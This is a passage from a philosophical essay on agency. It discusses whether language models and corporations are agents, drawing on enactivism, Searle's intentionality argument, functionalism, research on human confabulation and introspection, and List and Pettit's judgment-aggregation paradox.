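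Models do best on the asymmetry condition. A bare model only reacts to prompts. But if developers give it memory, tools and a way to plan, its earlier outputs shape its later inputs, and more of what happens next comes from the model. Barandiaran and Almendros still classify such a model as an automaton, and call it a "library-that-talks". Its text has the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from text written by people with purposes.

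They don't claim this must always be so, and they leave room for a genuinely digital form of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise state in *Defining Agency* that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes that sustain one another could be habits or social practices instead of chemical reactions.

### A firm in debt and a woman on hunger strike

That concession matters for the supermarket company, which has a good claim to be an agent under the wording of the definition. Buying brings in flour, baking turns it into bread, and sales pay for both, so each process would soon stop without the others. If the money runs out, the company ceases to exist. When that becomes likely, it closes shops and raises prices.

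Unpaid suppliers stop delivering whatever the law says, so a company's need to stay solvent doesn't come only from company law. This is a reply to the objection that the law imposes both that need and the company's boundary from outside. Tomczyk argues that groups can meet the three conditions without being alive themselves, although only because their members are alive. If that is right, the claim that only living things are agents is too strong. The argument for it supports requiring that agents maintain themselves, which living things do most clearly.

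Having something to lose can't be sufficient, though; the conditions have to work together. Suppose the hotel chain makes the purchasing system pay for its own computing out of a commission, and switches it off if the account is empty. The system now has to earn money to keep running, but it still doesn't produce or repair any of its parts, and it would be surprising if a new billing arrangement had made it an agent.

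People who act against their own survival raise the opposite problem. If an agent's norms came only from staying alive, a woman on hunger strike would be failing like a bacterium that swims away from sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this conclusion by allowing psychological and cultural norms as well as biological ones. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a web of habits that she keeps up by acting. On their account, the hunger striker is preserving her identity as someone who won't give in.

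It is harder to see self-preservation in a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, since he ends his habits along with his body. A woman who leaves the religion she grew up in is also trying to undo much of who she has been. Each may be preserving some deeper commitment, but if every aim can count as preserving an identity, self-preservation no longer explains which aims are the agent's own.

Enactivists would then need another reason to deny that a trained model's goals are its own. Their best reason is that the model's activity doesn't sustain those goals. The hunger striker's resolve may grow each time she refuses a meal, but answering a question doesn't change an ordinary language model's weights. This difference is real, but engineers could reduce it by letting a model keep learning as it runs.

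### Meaning that belongs to the system

Searle's objection to machine agency concerns intentionality rather than survival. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which is broader than intending to do something. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard". Her thought is about the dog and means something to her, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived from its users and designers. If there is no dog, she is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a 15°C room is merely faulty.

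Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't produce intrinsic intentionality. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand the symbols either, since it also only manipulates them by rules.

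Barandiaran and Almendros, who also deny that language models are agents, distrust this example. They estimate that doing by hand the arithmetic GPT-3 needs to summarise one short essay would take a person about 500 million years of full-time work. Our sense of what the man in the room would understand may not be reliable for a process of that size. This makes the thought experiment weaker evidence that the process involves no understanding, though it doesn't show that the process does involve it.

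Keshet builds an argument about moral responsibility on Searle's distinction:

1. Only agents that can bear commitments are morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
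5. So language models are not morally responsible for what they produce.

The title refers to how models produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The purchasing system might give 60% to an offer of £300 a tonne and 40% to £310. If it offers £310 today and £300 tomorrow on the same information, the only difference is the random draw, though it may look like a change of mind. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

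This is correct, but it doesn't show that a model can't choose. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet wouldn't count that as choosing either. Randomness also doesn't rule out authorship. If the baker can't decide between two prices and tosses a coin, the new price is still hers, because she decided to use the coin and she stands by the result. So the argument depends on whether the system can stand by anything.

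According to Keshet, someone who makes a promise understands that she is bound by it and can later admit that she broke it. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and then defend breaking one in another conversation, and Keshet holds that it has no capacity to reconcile the two. But people contradict themselves about promises too. Researchers can test whether a model can resolve such a conflict when someone points it out, and then keep to the answer. They can't settle this question just by describing how the model selects tokens.

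### What "intrinsic" could mean

Keshet says that intrinsic intentionality is meaningful "for the subject itself", and tries to stay neutral about what it consists in. One natural reading is that the subject experiences the meaning. Manuel Velasquez, whose work on corporations Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, takes this view when he ties intrinsic intentionality to having a conscious mind. On this reading, the claim that agents need intrinsic intentionality already includes the claim that they must be conscious, so the first can't be used to argue for the second. The reading also needs qualifying, because the baker still believes that flour is expensive when she is asleep. At most, she must be able to become conscious of her belief.

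"Intrinsic" could instead mean that a state is about something whether or not anyone interprets it, which doesn't mention consciousness. A bacterium's chemical sensors might qualify, since they guide it towards sugar, and a false signal is bad for the bacterium whatever an observer thinks. But this explanation relies on the bacterium's need to survive to define error, so it turns the argument from intentionality into a version of the argument from life. Without that standard, we would have to explain what makes a state about something by its causes and effects, and a machine's states could meet such a test.

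Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, explains commitment without relying on consciousness or survival. Being committed to a claim means having a position in a practice whose participants can challenge one another, demand reasons and impose penalties. Language models produce sentences that people assess, but they have no such position, and Fenoglio thinks that greater capability wouldn't give them one. The account is clear, but it makes owning a commitment depend on a system's relations with others, which is nearly the opposite of "intrinsic". Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

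I don't see how to define "intrinsic" in a way that excludes all machines in principle without relying on consciousness or something equally disputed. Consciousness may still be relevant to agency, but those who think it is required have to argue for that directly.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does. The belief that it will rain is a state that arises from evidence such as a forecast and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. Anything with states that play these roles has beliefs, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this view makes it hard to deny that language models are agents, which is one of their reasons for rejecting it.

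Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also require the system's internal states to interact in the right way, so a lookup table that gave all the right answers could still fail their test. Keshet says that even the right internal organisation would leave out meaning and ownership, while functionalists say that these are part of the organisation.

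*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the functionalists some support by examining common arguments for denying that language models have mental states. One argument is that a model is only multiplying matrices, or only predicting the next token. This would rule out beliefs only if the mechanical explanation competed with the mental one and was the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. We can explain the baker's hand movements by her neurons without denying that she wanted to change the price. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" looks like a logic task, so training a model to predict text doesn't show that it can't reason.

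They add that "it multiplies matrices" fits every output equally well, so it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail. Attributing an ability to the model does make predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. The same reasoning counts against Keshet's claim that, because statistical correlations govern models' behaviour, models don't respond to reasons. Keshet considers his account compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's, but whether a model's mechanism is statistical doesn't settle whether the model would pass their test.

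Other sceptics point to strange mistakes that models make. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks rather than as separate letters, so the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People also make mistakes that don't show a general inability. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

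Grzankowski and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a thin sense, defined by causal role, when the models meet the conditions. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and they allow that the human reports a model was trained on may fully explain its own reports of experience. They also place rational deliberation and moral agency among the more demanding capacities. Their critique therefore removes some bad arguments for Keshet's conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. It also challenges the enactivists, who still have to explain why a system with the right beliefs and desires must also maintain itself before it can act.

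### No agency to compare

On either restrictive view, the purchasing system has no agency to compare with the baker's. That would remain true even if it bought flour for ten thousand hotels and predicted every harvest correctly. The grain market would also have no agency unless it maintained itself or had a mind.

The two views may disagree about whether the supermarket company is an agent. Enactivists could count it as one if it maintains itself in the right way, and could then ask how much agency it has, since Di Paolo holds that adaptivity comes in degrees. Anyone who requires a conscious mind would exclude the company unless it had a conscious mind of its own, separate from its staff's.

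Denying that a system is an agent changes whom we credit or blame for what it does, but doesn't make it less powerful. Keshet assigns responsibility to the designers, deployers, users and institutions behind a model. Barandiaran and Almendros expect AI systems to greatly extend the agency of people who can afford the best ones, while most others use cheaper versions. If the hotel chain used its purchasing system to buy all the flour in the region, Barandiaran and Almendros would say that its managers had become more powerful agents, and the baker would have good reason to complain to those managers.

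## How well people know why they act

Anyone who doubts that the purchasing system knows why it raised its offer is probably comparing it with someone like the baker, who can tell us her reasons. But people's explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong, and since the 1970s psychologists have tried to measure how often. Typically, they change a factor that affects what people do, ask them why they acted as they did, and see whether they mention that factor.

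### The stockings on the right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, which isn't an ordinary reason for liking stockings the way knit or sheerness is. When the interviewer suggested that position might have influenced their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

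Psychologists call a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that doesn't match its causes confabulation. People may confabulate even about their own good ideas, as Norman Maier found in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it as a pendulum. Most people missed this until Maier, wandering around the room, casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint, even when he kept asking how they got the idea. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier knew didn't help. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

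People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

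Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own actions and feelings by using shared theories about what usually causes what. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. If so, an outsider should be able to explain her enjoyment about as well as she can.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. They varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the influence of each factor from a one-line description.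 The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

| Rating | Women's reports and the actual effects | Women's reports and the observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were right about what had influenced their intelligence ratings, but the observers' guesses were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in similar ways. These shared mistakes support Nisbett and Wilson's theory more than the correct answers do, since two groups could reach the right answer by different methods. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess. This tests for privileged access, a way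 of knowing one's own states that outsiders with the same public evidence don't have.

### Doubts about the 1977 evidence

Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admitted that some shoppers might have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly, and that the influences they studied were often only one cause among several. In one experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later took a test in which they might, for example, name Tide when asked for a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average rate of related answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave a related answer would probably have given it anyway. A student who explained the answer by saying "My mother uses Tide" could have been right, but the experiment can't show which students were.

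The study of the job applicant is also weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation compares only five factors, so a result of 0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. The "actual effects" are differences between group averages, so the study didn't measure how much the spilled coffee mattered to any particular woman. A 1978 reply reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own mental processes. It also criticised Nisbett and Wilson for never defining the processes that people supposedly couldn't report.

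Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what people have to report and when. People can describe what they are attending to quite accurately, for example by thinking aloud as they multiply two numbers or by listing the steps right afterwards. They do much worse when asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. On this view, a shopper who never thought "this pair is on the right" could be wrong about how position affected her choice and still remember accurately what she did think about.

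### A swapped photograph and a shovel

The stocking experiment shows a pattern across a group, but it doesn't show that any one person's explanation was false. Hall, Johansson and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to show this for individuals. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they explain that they wanted to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous without leading to a research programme.

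Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other face instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they later said they had noticed. Participants with unlimited time noticed more often, but making the two faces less alike had no effect.

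Most of those who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features can't have been why they chose. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them. Similar tricks with jam and tea also worked most of the time, and people noticed no more than half of the swaps even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

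The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that we can't pick out true explanations by how sincere or detailed they sound. They also mention a more radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reports are the ones that need defending. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this, because false explanations could resemble true ones even if they were rare. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as saying "because she smiled" about a solemn face, so they hadn't entirely lost track of why they chose.

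The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described a more extreme case, a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. In such patients, each half sees only one side of a scene, and usually only the left half can speak. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the patient's left half and a snowy scene to his right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

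His explanation for choosing the shovel can't have been right, because the half of his brain that chose it had never seen the claw. The half that spoke hadn't seen the snow, yet he answered without hesitating or saying that he didn't know. The case shows that someone can explain an action fluently without any access to its cause. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains confabulate, because in them the information normally passes between the two halves.

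### When people's reports are accurate

More recent experiments have found that people can know a great deal about their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes described in a table by nine features, such as size and kitchen quality. Another group chose between films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one of their choices. Afterwards, everyone reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

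To check these reports, Morris and his co-authors estimated the weights from the choices themselves. In the standard model, the value of a home is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how well the home scores on a feature and w is how much the person cares about that feature. Suppose a buyer gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen has a value of 0.72, while one that scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen has a value of 0.48. She will probably choose the first home, though the model allows for some randomness. Given 100 of her choices, a computer can find the weights that fit them best.

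Only about 40% of people seemed to choose by this full calculation. The rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single feature or counting every feature they cared about equally. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full calculation, so they might have marked accurate reports as wrong. To avoid this, Morris and his co-authors fitted six models to each person's choices.

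For each person, they then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 for the homes, 0.86 when a second group chose between newly generated homes, and 0.57 for the films. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

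These results surprised people in the field. When the team described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation, their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

The study also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and could earn money by accurately describing how that person had chosen. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for the homes and 0.32 for the films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. So people knew something about their choices that they hadn't inferred from watching themselves choose.

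Morris and colleagues think this extra knowledge probably comes from introspection, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other sources. For example, a participant might already have known that she hates small homes. Her report would then be weaker evidence of introspection, but if she chose the bigger home because she hates small ones, and says so, she still knows why she chose it.

The task probably overstates how well people know why they make choices in everyday life, because the features were in a labelled table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The study with new homes replicated the result and the one with films extended it, but the same team ran both, so an independent replication would be useful. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People who thought of themselves as insightful did no better than others, so confidence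 in our self-knowledge may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

Knowing how much size mattered to a choice is also different from knowing that the order of the options affected it. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested whether people notice influences like order. They gave 727 people tasks that produce well-known biases, including the halo effect, where liking someone makes their other qualities seem better. The correlations between how much people said each bias had affected them and the measured effects were between 0.3 and 0.45. People therefore have some awareness of influences that Nisbett and Wilson thought were hidden, but apparently much less than they have of the features they base their choices on. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can even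 introspect successfully on three classic visual biases, which psychologists widely assume to be inaccessible to introspection.

### Knowing the aim and not the cause

We usually know what our actions are for, but we often don't know what caused our preferences. The people at the stocking table knew they were pointing to the best pair in order to answer a survey, but they didn't know what had made that pair seem best. Similarly, the baker may know that she is raising her price to keep the shop solvent without knowing why £3.20 felt right and £3.10 didn't. Perhaps she had just seen £3.20 on a parking meter.

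Given this distinction, most of the evidence doesn't count against Anscombe's view. A true answer to her question "Why?" gives what someone is aiming at or sees as good about an action, and needn't mention everything that made the action appealing. Nisbett and Wilson largely agree. They grant that people know more about their own plans than observers do, and that private knowledge of their intentions can make people better at explaining what they do.

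But the experiments give this defence little support. Participants could hardly be wrong about their aims, because the experimenters had told them what to do. Nisbett and Wilson base their concession on what nearly all psychologists and philosophers would say, not on an experiment. The baker's case also blurs the distinction between aims and causes, because keeping the shop solvent and matching her rival are both aims, and she may be wrong about which one caused her to act. None of these studies measured how often people make that mistake.

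"Because it's sheerer" is also a good answer to Anscombe's question, so it matters whether the shoppers who gave such answers were confabulating. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may hold off choosing the garments they see first. If this habit made the last pair look sheerer to a shopper, and she chose it for that reason, she was wrong about the stockings but right about her reason, like the baker who raises her price because of a false rumour of a shortage. But if she first thought of sheerness when the interviewer asked, she made her reason up. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking case are wrong about what introspection should be able to tell us.

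Anscombe's shopper compares his basket with his list and corrects the basket, but most participants shown the swapped photographs accepted the wrong face without complaint. One explanation is that their intention was much vaguer than a shopping list. They meant to pick the more attractive face, and once a photograph was in front of them, they could recognize it as the wrong one only from memory. They may still have known what they were doing when they pointed, but the finding suggests that an intention may not contain enough detail for someone to notice when the result is wrong.

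The split-brain patient is harder for Anscombe to explain. She could say that the half of his brain that spoke knew what his left hand was doing only by looking, so the pointing wasn't that half's intentional action. But then he should have rejected the question "Why?", as people do when asked about a twitch, and instead he gave a reason. So being willing to answer "Why?" isn't enough to show that someone acted for a reason they know.

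### Explanations that come true later

Velleman's theory fits confabulation better in one respect. If people want to make sense to themselves, we should expect them to find some explanation when the real one is hidden, and to be inclined to act in line with it afterward. A shopper who explains her choice by saying she likes sheer stockings now has a reason to expect that she will choose sheer ones, and next time she may look for them. Her false explanation of the first choice may then help cause the second.

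Some experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review support the idea that false beliefs about oneself can change behaviour. In 1967, Valins and Ray showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of snakes, while playing them what they were told was their own heartbeat. The sounds were fake and never sped up when a snake appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. They seemed to have concluded that they were less afraid than they had thought, but when asked, they didn't report being any less afraid. If a new view of themselves was guiding them, they couldn't state it, whereas Velleman's account requires people to understand what they are doing.

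Even when an explanation guides what someone does next, it can't make her the author of what she has already done. The patient might then choose a broom because he now thinks he is cleaning out a chicken shed. He would know why he chose the broom, but he would still be wrong about why he chose the shovel. Velleman can therefore treat confabulation as a way of gaining control over later actions, provided the explanation guides them. Someone who invents a new story every time and never acts on any of them makes sense of her behaviour but gains no control over it.

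### A standard that people can meet

These results make it hard to use self-knowledge to separate full agents from other systems. If a full agent must never confabulate, the purchasing system fails whenever it invents its one-line explanation, but so do the shoppers, most of the people in the photograph experiment and everyone who credited Maier's useless hint. If a full agent only has to know its aim, people will usually pass, but the purchasing system might too, by correctly stating the target it was given.

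Even requiring a modest average, rather than a perfect record, would exclude some ordinary adults, because some people in the home-rental study did worse than chance. Few of us would conclude that they aren't full agents. It seems better to apply the standard to individual actions than to whole agents. The baker could then be a full agent when she raises her price to cover her costs, but less than a full agent when she settles on £3.20.

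We would still need a way to tell which explanations reflect knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's explanations with those of observers is a good test because it doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. People passed it when explaining their choices of homes and films, but seem to have failed it when explaining their ratings of the job applicant's likeability. Researchers can give the same test to a language model, with another model as the observer.

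## Whether organisations are agents, and greater ones than people

Nisbett and Wilson could question the person who had chosen the stockings, but it isn't clear whom to ask at the supermarket company. The members of its pricing committee may have voted for the higher bread price for different reasons, and the press officer who answers the phone wasn't at the meeting. We also need to know whether the company had a reason of its own or only the people who work there did.

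### How a vote becomes a company's decision

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies have reasons of their own because each has an internal decision structure. Fourie summarises this structure as an organisational flow chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together, these turn the actions of individuals into actions of the company. If the committee's members agree over a drink that bread should cost more, the price doesn't change, but if they vote for the increase at a scheduled meeting, the company has raised its price.

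French took from Davidson the idea that one event can have several descriptions. When a board votes on a new price, a member may raise her hand to please the chairman, and under that description the vote is her own act. But if the decision carries out established company policy, French thought we could also describe it as done for the company's reasons, based on a corporate desire and a corporate belief. The company's reason for the new price could then be to protect its margin, even if no member voted for that reason.

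Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, offers a simpler argument that large companies are distinct from their members. In 1985 Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs were the same agent. This shows that Apple wasn't Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers who defeated him. Kuipers accepts that we can describe the episode as office politics, but he thinks the politics was also how Apple reached its decision, much as competition between neurons determines which ones fire. He doesn't extend this to tiny companies, whose agency he can't distinguish from their founders', so the baker wouldn't create a second agent by turning her shop into a limited company.

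List argues from how social scientists work. Economists use the same models of rational choice to explain the behaviour of firms and people, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List thinks we can't make sense of how such collectives behave without treating them as agents, and that this provisionally justifies believing that they are agents. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds.

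The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing about them. Even workers on strike needn't form a group agent, since we can explain the strike by what each worker wants and expects. But a company whose directors are fighting over its future may still be an agent if we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

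Some economists would deny that we need to treat firms as agents. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) calls the firm a legal fiction in which people with conflicting aims reach an equilibrium, and compares its behaviour to a market's. Their approach explains what the single-agent model misses, such as why a manager who owns few shares spends the company's money on a nicer office. List could reply that a rival chain would still forecast next month's bread price better by assuming that the company wants to protect its margin than by studying the incentives of forty managers. That seems right, but it makes the company an agent only where the single-agent model best explains its behaviour.

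### Acting "as if"

Manuel Velasquez objects that a company's acts never originate in the company. Fourie considers this the strongest sustained objection. Velasquez holds that an act originates in whoever forms the intention and carries it out by moving their own body. Somebody typed the new bread price into the system after somebody else told her to. The company's structure shaped what they intended, but the intentions were theirs.

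French and his successors often point out that a company can do things that none of its members does. The supermarket company raised prices in several hundred shops, and no employee did that. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, traces a core argument of this type to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A sack of flour weighs 25 kilograms and no grain in it does, but the flour is nothing more than the grains. Likewise, a company could have properties that no member has and still be nothing more than its members.

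Velasquez accepts that we can talk about companies as if they had intentions. We may be describing a company by analogy, as when someone says it is nervous about its rivals, or deciding how to treat it, as when courts must by law deal with it as though it had intended something. Neither gives the company the kind of intention a person has, which Velasquez thinks requires a conscious mind.

List sides with the functionalists and thinks the "hardware" of an agent can be social as well as biological or electronic. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. If he is right, the company's sales forecasts and targets could be real beliefs and goals without anyone experiencing them on the company's behalf. Velasquez's analysis of origination is more convincing about who carries out an act than about who decides on it, since the typist who entered the price decided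 nothing. But Velasquez can trace the act to her manager, who did decide. To show that tracing acts to individuals always leaves something out, List needs a case in which the group's attitude differs from its members'.

Philip Pettit and List also appeal to cases where people seem to deserve less blame than the harm calls for. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company itself as responsible would account for the rest of the blame.

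Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that a bad outcome doesn't come with a fixed amount of responsibility that we must assign to someone. Pettit also fears that people would set up companies to do wrong without blame. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that those people would be to blame for setting up a company with that aim. Whoever is right about blame, our wanting someone to hold responsible is no evidence that a further agent exists. List recognises this, since he doesn't look for a culprit after an earthquake. He thinks a company can fill the gap in responsibility because he has already argued that it is an agent.

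### Three judges and a contract

The case List needs comes from law. A court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Legal doctrine makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use an example in which three judges reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
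| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the court votes only on liability, it finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, it finds him liable.

Suppose the court votes that the defendant is not liable, and the plaintiff's lawyer asks why she lost. Most of the judges think there was a valid contract, and most think the defendant breached it. Judges 1 and 2 can each give a reason for the verdict, but each thinks the other's reason is false. The court has no consistent reason for its verdict that a majority accepts.

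Voting on the premises gives the court a good reason for its verdict, but two of the three judges reject that verdict. List and Pettit describe a case in which every member rejects the group's decision. Three people who own the company they work for are considering whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each owner doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three owners vote against the sacrifice. If the votes on the premises settle the matter, the company gives up the pay rise anyway.

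List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They look for a rule that meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that consistent people might hold.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of support always gets the same result.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

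The proof for the court starts with three claims that each have the support of two judges: there was a valid contract, there was a breach, and the defendant isn't liable. Since the rule treats all members and all propositions equally, the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it holds that he breached a valid contract and isn't liable, which is contradictory. If it rejects them, it must accept their opposites, because its set of judgments has to be complete. It then holds that there was no contract and no breach, and that he is liable, which is also contradictory. The proof is shorter with an even number of judges, because they could divide equally over whether there was a valid contract. The claim and its denial would then have the same support, and the court would have to accept both or neither.

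Real groups manage by giving something up, and how they do so affects what their reasons are. They can give one member the authority to decide, as company boards often have in practice. The company's reasons are then that person's reasons, which solves the problem but makes it harder to see the company as a separate agent. Or members can talk until their views line up, so that they could stand in a row with everyone who says yes on one side of everyone who says no, in the same order for every question. Majority voting among an odd number of members then gives consistent results, and the group holds the views of the middle member.

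A group can also require more than a bare majority. List and Pettit show that a group deciding k questions will avoid contradictions if it endorses only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. The court has three questions, so it needs more than two thirds, which means all three judges must agree. In the example, it would decide nothing. Most groups can't wait for that much agreement.

The remaining practical option is to give some questions priority, as the court does when it votes on premises. But the members must agree on which questions come first, and what one person takes as a premise another may take as a conclusion. Past decisions raise the same issue. A political party that promised lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June may find in September that it has to cut other spending. It can break an earlier promise or accept a cut that most of its members would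 have voted against. Theorists have since worked out for which sets of propositions consistent judgments are possible under related conditions, as *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) reports.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that talk of a group's beliefs is shorthand for what its members believe, because no member of the employee-owned company believes that the sacrifice is worth making. It is less of a problem for Velasquez, who can say that the decision originated in each employee's intentions to vote and to abide by the rule. The example shows that a group can have a reason that none of its members has. Whether the group acts for that reason, or only as if it did, still depends on whether acting for a reason requires a mind.

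It also shows that a group's self-knowledge isn't the sum of its members' self-knowledge. All three judges may know exactly why they voted as they did, but if the court votes on the conclusion, it has no shared reason to know. If it votes on the premises, it has a reason it can state, and under its own rules that reason produces the verdict.

Even that reason can be one that most of the judges believe is false. Suppose Judge 1 is determined to let the defendant go free and knows that the votes on the premises will decide the case. She can also vote against the contract's validity, even though she thinks it was valid. The court then rules by two votes to one that there was no valid contract, and gives this as its reason for letting him go. Two of the three judges, including Judge 1, believe that the contract was valid.

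### Whether groups choose better than people

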